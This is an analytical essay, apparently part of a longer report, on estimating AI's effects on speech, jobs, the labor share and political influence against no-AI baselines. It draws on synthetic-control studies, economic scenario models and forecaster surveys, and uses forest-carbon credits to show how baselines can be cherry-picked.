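*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applies synthetic control to AI. Its current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, after a filter removed those that sounded scripted. A chatbot may have put excess words such as "delves" into written abstracts, but speakers in unscripted conversation have to come up with the words themselves.

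ChatGPT reached most of the English-speaking world at about the same time, which left no similar country to use as a donor, so Yakura and colleagues used other words as donors. They first had several GPT models edit scientific abstracts and measured which words became more common. The clearest case was "delve". After GPT-3.5 edited one set of abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times as high.

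To choose donors for "delve", they kept only words that the models neither favored nor avoided. They also left out the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because a speaker who says "delve" instead of a similar word changes the frequency of both. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT came out. The synthetic control is a weighted average of a few of these, mainly "arc" (24 percent), "dose" (20), "convey" (16), "trauma" (12) and "Mars" (11).

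This list is odd because it isn't obvious why the use of "dose" or "Mars" should have kept moving with the use of "delve". "Dose" may have followed the pandemic, and "Mars" the news about space missions. The placebo tests are somewhat reassuring because they measure how large the errors of such mixtures usually are.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 63 percent. The control's typical error in monthly frequency rose from about 13 percent before the release to about 29 percent after it. The ratio of squared errors, after to before, was 4.2, higher than for any of the 100 placebo words. When the researchers moved the supposed release to 28 earlier dates, the words that ChatGPT favors most showed almost no change in trend around those dates.

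The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, at a little over 30 percent. In a sample of all kinds of podcasts it was 9 percent, which could easily be chance, and in sports podcasts there was no rise.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it was 35 percent below its synthetic control in the mixed sample and 15 percent below in science and technology podcasts, though the interval for the latter figure includes zero. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped overusing it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their synthetic controls.

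If speakers avoided "delve" so as not to sound like a chatbot, a fall below the baseline is also an AI effect. The sign of the estimate therefore depends on the period measured, and someone who measured only the last six months might conclude that ChatGPT had made people use the word less.

### An experiment, and a doubt about the donors

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, for example "mug" and never "cup", and they randomized which word each participant saw. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's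 vocabulary.

Random assignment makes this comparison much cleaner than the podcast one, because each group is the baseline for the other and the experiment needs no synthetic control. But it doesn't compare a world with AI to one without it. Without chatbots, participants would have had other conversations and picked up other words from them. Yakura and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect as similar in size to what other studies have found in conversations between humans.

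The researchers' main worry about the podcast study is interference, meaning that AI may also have affected the donor words. They write that they can't rule out that ChatGPT changed how often people say "arc" and "convey". The estimated effect on "delve" is 44 percent, but the true effect would be 51 percent if ChatGPT had made the donor words 5 percent more common, and 37 percent if it had made them 5 percent less common.

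They reply that even then, the gap between favored and neutral words reflects ChatGPT's preferences. This is a good defense of the claim that those preferences have spread into speech. It doesn't show how far speech has moved from what it would have been without AI, because a change that affected all words equally would create no gap.

Even a perfect estimate for "delve" would be of little use for measuring human influence, because a podcast host who says "delve" instead of "explore" still chooses the guests, the questions and the opinions. Yakura and colleagues suggest that more important associations and habits of thought may spread in the same way, but they did not measure any. The later fall in the word's use could even be evidence of human influence, since people seem to have noticed a habit that came from a machine and dropped it. Habits that are harder to notice than a single word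 may also be harder to drop.

### No large economy without AI

The first difficulty in building a synthetic control for a whole society would be finding donors. Abadie and colleagues had 12 years of data after California's vote before anti-smoking measures had spread too widely for other states to serve as donors. The measures spread partly because California's program appeared to work. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release. No large economy is now free of AI, and the countries that use it least tend to be poor or isolated, so a mixture of them is unlikely to track the United States or Germany over twenty years.

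AI also affects countries that hardly use it. Investment in American data centers raises incomes in Taiwan and Korea, where companies make the chips. A call center in Manila can lose its contracts because a client in Ohio has bought a chatbot, whether or not anyone in Manila uses one. If the weights are otherwise right, what the method measures is

estimated AI effect = AI effect in the affected country − weighted average of the AI effects in the donors

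In the example with three donors, the estimated loss of human influence was 5 points. If AI had also lowered human influence in the donor countries by 3 points on average, the true loss would be 8 points. If AI had raised it there by 2 points, the true loss would be 3. If AI had the same effect everywhere, the estimate would be zero, however large that effect was.

Abadie (2021) discusses the same problem for German reunification in 1990. The synthetic control for West Germany's income per person consists of Austria (42 percent), the United States (22), Japan (16), Switzerland (11) and the Netherlands (9). But reunification may have slowed growth in neighboring countries, for instance if West German firms invested in East Germany instead of Austria, which would make the estimated cost to West Germany too low. Because the weights are public, a reader who knows something about Austria's economy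 can judge the probable direction of the error.

Dropping the neighbors would reduce interference but probably worsen the match, because neighbors tend to experience the same economic shocks. This problem is worse for AI, because the countries most similar to the United States are rich, trade with it a great deal and use the same chatbots.

Interference can also happen within a country. If teams that use AI win customers from human-only teams, the human-only teams lose influence because of AI, so comparing the two understates the loss or even makes it look like a gain. Someone who never uses a chatbot can also pick up its vocabulary from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 speakers in which a single source kept repeating one word. The word became more common even among speakers who had no direct contact with the source.

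The method has two other limitations even if the donors are unaffected. Abadie warns that it can't distinguish a small effect from the ordinary fluctuations of a volatile indicator, although it can remove fluctuations that the donors share. It could miss a one-point effect of AI on the labor share, for example. The method also assumes that nobody reacts in advance. A company that stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work in two years lowers the indicator before AI arrives. Abadie recommends dating the intervention earlier in such cases, which doesn't bias the estimate but leaves fewer unaffected years for choosing the weights.

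### Places without ChatGPT

Some countries lacked access to ChatGPT for a short time. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) uses data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare 120 countries where the chatbot was available at its launch with 27 where it was not. Using synthetic control and two related methods, Quispe and Grijalba found that access increased the number of code uploads, projects and active developers relative to population.

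This evidence is early and limited. The data end in March 2023, so only two quarters count as the period with ChatGPT, which came out a month before the end of the first. The version of ChatGPT studied is now several generations old. The study also compares countries with and without official access, and some programmers in the 27 countries without it probably used ChatGPT through a foreign connection, which would make the estimated effect too small.

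Quispe and Grijalba also summarize two studies from 2023 that used similar restrictions. In one, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT, with programmers in France and Austria. The Italians became less likely to release new software. However, people who lose a tool they are used to are in a different position from people who never had it and kept their old ways of working.

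The other study, by Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, is closer to human influence. It looked at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. After ChatGPT's release, the number of posts there fell relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was restricted. It also fell relative to a mathematics forum, where the researchers expected ChatGPT to have less effect.

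Kulveit and colleagues want to track, among other things, how knowledge and culture pass from person to person, and a programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a stranger changes this slightly. Programmers do not necessarily have less influence as a result, since many of them presumably got a better answer sooner. The comparison has also become harder to repeat. China restricts ChatGPT but has popular chatbots of its own, so a Chinese forum is no longer a baseline without AI.

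### Young workers in exposed jobs

When no place is free of AI, researchers can compare people it affects more with people it affects less. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could help with or take over.

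Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10 percent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the exposed occupations employed 19 percent fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole.

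The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, and AI may have affected both. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 in the more exposed occupations and 47 in the others, or 98 in total. The table shows how many jobs this age group would have lost to AI under three assumptions about the less exposed occupations. In all three cases, we assume that employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

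| What AI did to less exposed jobs | Change in both groups without AI | Young workers employed without AI | Observed | Jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained all the workers that exposed jobs lost | −2% | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Nothing | +10% | 110 | 98 | 12 |
| Slowed their growth as well | +15% | 115 | 98 | 17 |

The gap is 19 percent in all three rows. In the first row, AI only moves young people from one kind of job to another, say from customer support to nursing assistance. In the last row, AI also reduces hiring in less exposed occupations, perhaps because AI investment has raised interest rates and builders have put off projects. We can't tell from the payroll data alone which row is closest to the truth.

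Comparing people by their exposure to AI is therefore a poor way to measure the losses that worry Kulveit and colleagues most. If a government needs its citizens less because it can tax automated firms, a nurse loses as much influence over it as a programmer, so comparing the two shows no loss.

The comparison also depends on both groups developing alike without AI, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 13 percentage points more than in the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost that lead by November 2022. Some of the later decline could be a continuation of this reversal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a return to normal should have stopped once the lead was gone, but the most exposed occupations fell behind by about another 18 points over the next three and a half years.

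Education is harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the estimate from 18 points to 9. If graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the smaller figure is the better one. But AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

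The result may also depend on the sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree well for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The main payroll sample follows a fixed set of firms, most of them fairly large. If young people found similar work at new or small companies instead, the sample would show the drop in hiring at its own firms but miss the jobs found elsewhere.

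Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. But the details fit an AI effect better than most alternative explanations. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and the results barely change when technology firms are excluded or after adjusting for exposure to interest rates.

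The study's most useful evidence about human influence concerns workers' leverage. Employers in exposed occupations have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Someone who can't get a first job has no work to withhold, and may never gain the experience that still seems to protect older workers. The base pay of young people who do have these jobs has kept up with that of young workers elsewhere, so they haven't clearly lost bargaining power. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations where AI exposure is greatest.

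## Economic models with AI switched off

If every worker in a country loses influence to AI at once, comparing workers with each other shows no loss. A structural model can show the loss because it doesn't need an unaffected group. Economists write equations for how firms choose between people and machines, how wages adjust and how much capital investors supply. They calibrate the model by choosing values that fit the real economy, then run it with and without AI. The run without AI is the baseline, and the difference between the two runs is the effect of AI.

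Furman's simulation of the data center boom worked this way, but it left out how AI changes people's work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes that change central to its model of the US economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published the paper in September.

### Who does which task

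In the model, firms produce everything by performing tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Each time a task comes up, they use either labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. Five numbers describe AI:

- m, its reach: the fraction of people's work that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- d, its diffusion: the fraction of that work that people or firms actually do with AI.
- a, the gain: how far AI lowers the cost of the work, in logarithms.
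- ψ, the automation share: the part of this AI-assisted work that AI does outright instead of helping a worker.
- ρ, the rate of new tasks: how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.

In the model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for others, and switching occupations is hard. The model includes no advances in robotics, so electricians and cooks keep all their tasks.

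If everyone has found work again, the labor share is

labor share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψmd × (e^(−a/2) − ρ)] × √(r ÷ r₀)

Here 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of labor and capital before AI, r is the rent firms pay for capital, and r₀ is that rent without AI. The a/2 and the square root come from assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which means firms can't easily replace one task with another.

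In the most extreme scenario, AI reaches half of people's work, and firms use it for 60 percent of that half, or 30 percent of the total. They automate nine-tenths of this, so 27 percent of people's work moves to capital. If spending on each task stayed the same, the labor share would fall from 60 to 43.8 percent. But the automated tasks become much cheaper and firms still need the remaining human work, so a larger share of their spending goes to people, and the labor share is 49.1 percent instead. Firms also want more capital than investors will supply at the old return, so the rent on capital rises and the labor share falls to about 45 percent.

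### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues put AI's reach at 14 percent, based on what people use Claude for at work, and its diffusion at 10 percent, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. The 2030 values are assumptions, and they assign them no probabilities.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
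| Reach (% of people's work) | – | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Diffusion (%) | – | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain where used (%) | – | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Automation share (%) | – | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Average wage, compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
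| Labor share (%) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The measured fall in cognitive wages depends on the baseline. Without AI, these wages would have risen by about 6 percent between mid-2026 and 2030. In the extreme scenario, they end up 11.5 percent below the level they would have reached without AI, but only about 6 percent below their mid-2026 level, so a comparison with the past would understate the loss by almost half.

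The choice of indicator matters even more. In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third larger than without AI and workers receive 45 percent of it, so their total pay is about the same as it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive all of the extra output, which raises their income by 81 percent. An indicator based on workers' total pay would therefore show no loss, even though the labor share is almost 15 percentage points lower.

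Leverage also shifts between groups of workers. Employment in cognitive occupations drops by more than a fifth, and unemployment among these workers reaches 17.9 percent. Other workers become relatively scarce, so wages in jobs such as construction and cleaning are 34 percent higher than without AI.

These figures show why a structural model can be better than comparing workers with different exposure to AI. In the extreme scenario, dividing the change in cognitive wages by the change in other wages gives a loss of 34 percent. The true loss is 11.5 percent. The comparison overstates it because AI also raised the other wages, which were supposed to be unaffected. A model run without AI avoids this error by providing a baseline in which AI affects neither group's wages.

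The results depend heavily on how much more capital investors supply when returns rise, which nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent on capital. Under that assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7 percent above the no-AI path. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below that path, and the labor share falls to 41.2 percent. If investors supply as much capital as is demanded at the old return, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher than without AI, and the labor share is 49.1 percent. The labor share falls by at least 10 points in every version of this scenario, but the average wage could rise or fall.

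### An economy where the labor share never moves

In the run without AI, new ideas make workers 1.67 percent more productive every year, and wages rise at the same rate. The workforce grows by 0.33 percent a year. Total pay and GDP therefore both grow by 2 percent a year, a pattern economists call balanced growth, and labor's share stays at 60 percent.

The share can stay constant from 2024 to 2030 only if technology such as warehouse robots, self-checkout machines and ordinary software takes over no work from people, or if new human tasks exactly make up for the work it takes. But Korinek and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that suggests otherwise. New tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 only about half as many tasks appeared as machines took over. Korinek and colleagues use this ratio of one half for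 AI in the modest scenario, but don't apply it to older technology in the run without AI.

We can test the assumption on years when AI had little effect. If the run without AI had started in 2000, it would have shown no change in the labor share by 2022, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series fell by 8.8 points over that period. Climate researchers check that a crop model reproduces recorded harvests before they remove climate change from it, and the economic model's run without AI would fail a similar check.

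A constant share may still be a reasonable guess for 2024 to 2030, since the recorded share was fairly stable in the 2010s. But it assumes that background drift is zero, which the calibration does not test.

The starting level matters less than the trend. Korinek and colleagues call 60 percent the conventional value for the US labour share, though the Penn World Table has 56.8 percent for 2023. Starting from that lower value, the same proportional reduction from AI would make the loss in the extreme scenario 14.0 percentage points instead of 14.8. The model also starts in 2024, so its no-AI baseline includes any influence that people had already lost to AI by then.

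### If the share would have fallen anyway

The fall of 8.8 points between 2000 and 2022 averages 0.4 points a year. At that rate, the share would fall by 2.4 points over the model's six years, from 60 to 57.6 percent, without AI. The table adds this decline to the runs with and without AI, because its causes would presumably continue in both.

| Scenario | AI effect (points) | Background drift (points) | Total loss (points) | Labor share in 2030 (%) |
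|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 57.0 |
| Substantial | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 53.7 |
| Extreme | 14.8 | 2.4 | 17.2 | 42.8 |

The drift is four times as large as the AI effect in the modest scenario but about a sixth as large in the extreme one. If AI reduces the share by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed number of points, the extreme effect falls slightly, to 14.2 points, and the modest effect stays at 0.6 points.

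The AI effect in the table is the same as in the paper, because the drift lowers the share equally in both runs. The error comes from comparing the recorded share with the model's constant 60 percent. In the modest scenario with drift, the recorded share in 2030 would be 57.0 percent, and AI would seem to have caused a loss of 3.0 points, five times its real effect.

Korinek and colleagues expect the data of the next few years to show which scenario is coming true. With this much drift, someone judging by the labor share alone could pick the wrong one, since 57.0 percent is closer to their figure for the substantial scenario (56.1) than to that for the modest one (59.4). GDP would help tell them apart, because it grows by 5.4 percent in the final year of the substantial scenario and by 2.4 percent in the modest one.

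Other estimates of the drift lead to a similar conclusion. The 2000–2019 trend in the national accounts, 0.19 points a year, gives a drift of 1.1 points. The longer fall that Crosby reports, from early 2000 to mid-2026, gives 2.5 points, although that period includes several years of AI. The modest AI effect is larger than the drift only if, without AI, the share would have fallen by less than 0.1 points a year or risen.

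Adding the drift to both runs assumes that AI and older technology take over different tasks. Suppose an insurer would have bought ordinary software to process claims by 2030 but uses AI instead. Those tasks would have moved to machines in either case, so the true AI effect is smaller than the modelled one.

The labor share since 2024 already fits a constant baseline poorly. With the paper's values for mid-2026, the labor share equation gives an AI effect so far of about 0.2 points in the modest scenario and 0.8 in the extreme one. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics quarterly series implies a fall of about 1.5 points in the two years to the third quarter of 2026. The rest of the fall could be background drift, an effect of AI that the model omits, or a temporary result of inflation. The model can't distinguish between these because it doesn't include inflation or a business cycle.

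### Asking forecasters instead

Another way to estimate AI's effect is to ask people what they expect the economy to look like with different amounts of AI progress. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

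Respondents made forecasts for three scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They also made an overall forecast that didn't assume any particular scenario. Their median forecasts for the labor share, which was 55.5 percent in 2025, were as follows.

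| AI progress by 2030 | Labor share in 2030 (%) | Labor share in 2050 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Moderate | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Rapid | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Overall forecast | 54.3 | 50.0 |

Even with slow AI progress, the economists expect the share to fall by 0.5 points by 2030 and 3.5 points by 2050. If slow progress stands in for a world without AI, these declines would happen anyway, and under rapid progress AI would lower the share by a further 3 points by 2030 and 7 points by 2050.

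Karger and colleagues make a calculation of this kind for labor force participation, the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62 percent in February 2026. For 2050, the median economist forecasts 59.2 percent with slow AI progress and 55.0 percent with rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, about 11 million people (they round it to 10 million), to AI. They add that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways, so the figure does not isolate AI's effect.

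This number depends heavily on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget and economic projections for Congress, expects participation to average 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, though this isn't a forecast of a world without AI either. Measured against that forecast, rapid progress would lower participation by 7.1 points, or about 19 million people.

The slow scenario includes too much AI to serve as a no-AI baseline. Economists expected workers to use generative AI in 8 percent of their hours by 2030 if progress was slow, 13 percent if it was moderate and 24 percent if it was rapid. A straight line through these figures and the labor share forecasts puts the labor share at about 56.4 percent with no AI use. Against that baseline, rapid progress would lower the share by 4.4 points in 2030, compared with 3 points against the slow scenario, and the share would have risen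 slightly without AI. This estimate is too rough to rely on because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows that treating slow progress as no AI could hide a third of the effect and make a slight rise without AI look like a fall.

Even 4.4 points is far below the 14.8 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, although the amount of AI use seems similar. The economists expect AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours, and in the extreme scenario it is involved in 30 percent of people's work. The results probably differ mainly because the extreme scenario assumes that firms automate nine-tenths of the work they do with AI and that no new tasks appear. The economists' 24 percent includes hours in which, for example, a lawyer uses a chatbot but still does the work and gets paid for it.

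Karger and colleagues also find that the economists disagree more about AI's effects than about its progress. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounts for 16 percent of the total variance in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario is likely accounts for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore do little to show how much influence people will lose to it.

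Korinek and colleagues also ran a survey, but they asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. They put the answers into their model, which gave a median labor share of 57.2 percent in 2030. This approach compares every answer with the same explicit no-AI economy. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, each respondent had to imagine how the economy would develop without AI and was not asked to write that forecast down.

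### Where politics is missing

Neither study provides a baseline for political influence. Korinek and colleagues list political economy among the forces they leave out, and the government in their model does little except tax households to pay for research. They calculate that in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers could keep the income they would have had without AI if the government transferred about 9 percent of GDP to them, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off.

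The model calculates the cost of this transfer but can't predict whether workers would receive it. Korinek and colleagues note that compensation usually doesn't happen on its own. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that it is even less likely, because a government that depends less on people's work has less reason to meet their demands.

Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, including a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one, which 57 percent of the public but 14 percent of the economists supported. Respondents estimated each policy's effect on growth and participation, leaving politics aside. Wealth is perhaps the closest thing to a measure of power in the survey. The economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of US wealth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 75 percent in their overall forecast. The survey doesn't cover how much influence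 wealth buys, so we can't work out from it how much influence the other households would lose.

To add politics to a structural model, economists would need an equation that links something like the labor share to how far a government responds to its citizens. The link might not be smooth. For example, governments might stop needing most workers' cooperation once the labor share falls below 55 percent (an invented threshold). In the substantial scenario, drift alone would bring the share to 57.6 percent and AI alone would bring it to 56.1, both above the threshold, but together they would bring it below the threshold, to 53.7.

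## How a modelled baseline can be manipulated

Anyone can look up an indicator's recorded value, but the no-AI baseline is an estimate. The easiest way to change the estimated effect of AI is therefore to change the baseline.

### Who gains from which baseline

An AI company that faces new regulation benefits if the model shows human influence falling even without AI, because most of the loss is then attributed to other causes. A campaign for stricter regulation benefits if the model shows that influence would have held steady or risen. A large estimate of AI's effect also suits some people who have no stake in AI, such as a trade minister whose voters blame imports for their lost jobs.

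Knowing who has a stake in the result isn't enough to predict which way a baseline will bias it. The Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, published the model in which the labor share would have stayed at 60 percent without AI. Comparing the recorded share with that constant level makes AI's effect look larger, not smaller.

The table lists six choices that can change the result.

| Choice | Makes AI's effect look smaller | Makes AI's effect look larger |
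|---|---|---|
| Window | Years in which the indicator fell quickly | Years in which it was high or rising |
| Form of the trend | A falling line | A flat level |
| Donors | Places where influence is falling, perhaps because of AI | Places where influence is rising |
| Predictors | Whichever set gives the smallest gap | Whichever set gives the largest gap |
| Outcome | Workers' total pay | The labor share |
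| Scope of "AI" | Generative AI only | All machine learning, including recommendation systems |

Changing only the time window and the form of the trend moved AI's estimated effect on the US labor share in 2025 from −2.3 to 3.9 points. Manipulation is hard to prove because most of these choices can be defended with a reasonable argument. It may also not be deliberate, since a researcher who expects a large effect may keep adjusting the model until it shows one.

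People can manipulate a historical baseline too, mainly through the start date, but a reader who distrusts the chosen year can easily look up another year. To check a modelled baseline, a reader has to rebuild the model, which few will do.

### Seven versions of one synthetic control

A formula sets the donors' weights in a synthetic control, but researchers choose the predictors, which are the values that the weighted average of the donors has to match before the event under study. This choice gives researchers room to manipulate the result. *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls* (Ferman, Pinto and Possebom, 2020) measured how much.

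They generated 10,000 artificial datasets of 20 units each, in which the event had no effect. For each dataset they built the synthetic control in seven ways, all similar to ones in published research. One version matched the indicator in every early period. Four others each used only some of those periods: the first three-quarters, the first half, the odd-numbered ones or the even-numbered ones. The sixth matched only the average over all early periods, and the seventh matched only the first, middle and last early values. They called a result significant if the supposedly affected unit ranked first of the 20 in the placebo test.

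Each of the seven versions alone gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. With 12 early periods, at least one of the seven gave a false positive about 14 percent of the time. That figure would be 5 percent if all seven always agreed and 30 percent if they were independent. Twelve periods is realistic, since annual data from 2011 to 2022 would provide that many.

A longer record hardly lowers the chance, which was still 13 to 15 percent with 400 early periods, mainly because of the two versions that use only the average or only three values. Without those two versions, the chance was about 11 percent with 12 periods and 8 percent with 400.

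In a 2018 working paper with the same title, Ferman and colleagues also tried the method on real US survey data on wages and employment. They picked states at random and pretended that a policy had started there. With 12 early years, the chance of at least one false positive was between 13 and 26 percent, depending on the outcome and on whether they studied men or women. They had already discarded versions that matched the early years badly, so a good match is not much protection against false positives.

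The choice can also matter in well-known studies. Ferman and colleagues repeated the study of German reunification's effect on income per person in 14 versions. West Germany ranked first among 17 countries in nine of them, the strongest result the test can give with so few countries. It ranked lower in the other five, once tenth. When they combined the versions that use many early values, they still concluded that reunification had lowered West German income in the long run. For California's tobacco program, every version they tried gave a significant result, though at different significance levels.

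Ferman and colleagues mainly recommend matching the indicator in all the early periods, which leaves the researcher nothing to choose. A researcher may have good reason to match other characteristics too, such as schooling or trade, but matching every early value would make these irrelevant. In that case, they recommend reporting several versions that each use many early values, and basing the conclusion on one test that combines them, for example by averaging their ratios. Accepting an effect whenever it appears in at least one version would bring back the inflated error rate, and requiring it to appear in every version would mean missing many real effects.

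These figures probably understate the problem, because the simulations varied only the predictors. A researcher who can also choose the donors, the indicator and the date of AI's arrival has far more than seven versions to try.

### When money depended on the baseline

In forest conservation, people have sold the gap between a baseline and a recorded value for nearly two decades. Under a scheme called REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation), a project protects a tropical forest and sells carbon credits. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and buyers use credits to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on

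avoided deforestation = baseline deforestation − observed deforestation

The baseline is an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. In the first generation of projects, developers selected a reference area, chose a forecasting method from an approved list, and usually kept the resulting baseline for ten years. A higher baseline gave them more credits to sell.

Thales West and colleagues tested these baselines in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023) by comparing 26 project sites in six countries with synthetic controls made from unprotected areas. Only eight sites showed any evidence of reducing deforestation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Credits could be counted from public information for 18 projects. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million, about 6 percent,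 matched real reductions.

A preprint of the same study (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) shows how far apart the two kinds of baseline were in Peru, where projects did best. Their baselines predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares of forest a year without the projects. The comparison with control areas suggests that the projects saved between 686 and 1,269 hectares a year, depending on how the researchers selected those areas.

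### The industry's objections

Verra, whose standard certified the projects, replied with *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*. It objected that the study covered only about a quarter of the 93 registered projects, and that some synthetic controls consisted of a single area. Many donors were hundreds of kilometers away and probably had different forests and different pressures on them. The project developer Permian Global pointed out in its *Response to West et al. (2023)* that the donor with the most weight for one forest near Colombia's Pacific coast was 900 kilometers away in the Amazon.

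Another objection is that past data don't show some threats. If developers choose forests that loggers are about to reach, comparing them with areas that have a similar history but no such threat will make the baseline too low. Verra also argued that West and colleagues relied on satellite data that misjudge forest loss. It cited Ferman and colleagues to argue that researchers can cherry-pick synthetic controls just as developers can cherry-pick forecasts.

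The last point is correct, but other researchers have got similar results. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. About a third of the projects had cut deforestation, and 35 million of the 228 million credits issued, or 15 percent, corresponded to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable.

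Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. The projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations justified. Nine large projects accounted for much of this excess, and without them the ratio was about 4. Three projects had saved more forest than they claimed.

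Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European Union dataset used in several of the evaluations showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median of 0.26 percent a year compared with 0.17 percent. West and colleagues used a different dataset, so this result doesn't fully answer the objection to their study, but missed deforestation can't explain why the other evaluations agree with theirs.

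The objection about hidden threats is harder to test because nobody has measured them. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how strong such threats would have to be to justify the credits. For many projects, they would have to be implausibly strong, according to the University of Oxford. The critics may therefore be right about individual projects, such as the one in Colombia, but their objections don't justify the total credits.

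### Error or manipulation?

A baseline can be too high without anyone having manipulated it. West and colleagues suggest that developers whose baselines were too high may have extended alarming past trends in good faith, kept the same baseline for ten years while conditions changed, or raised it on purpose to earn more.

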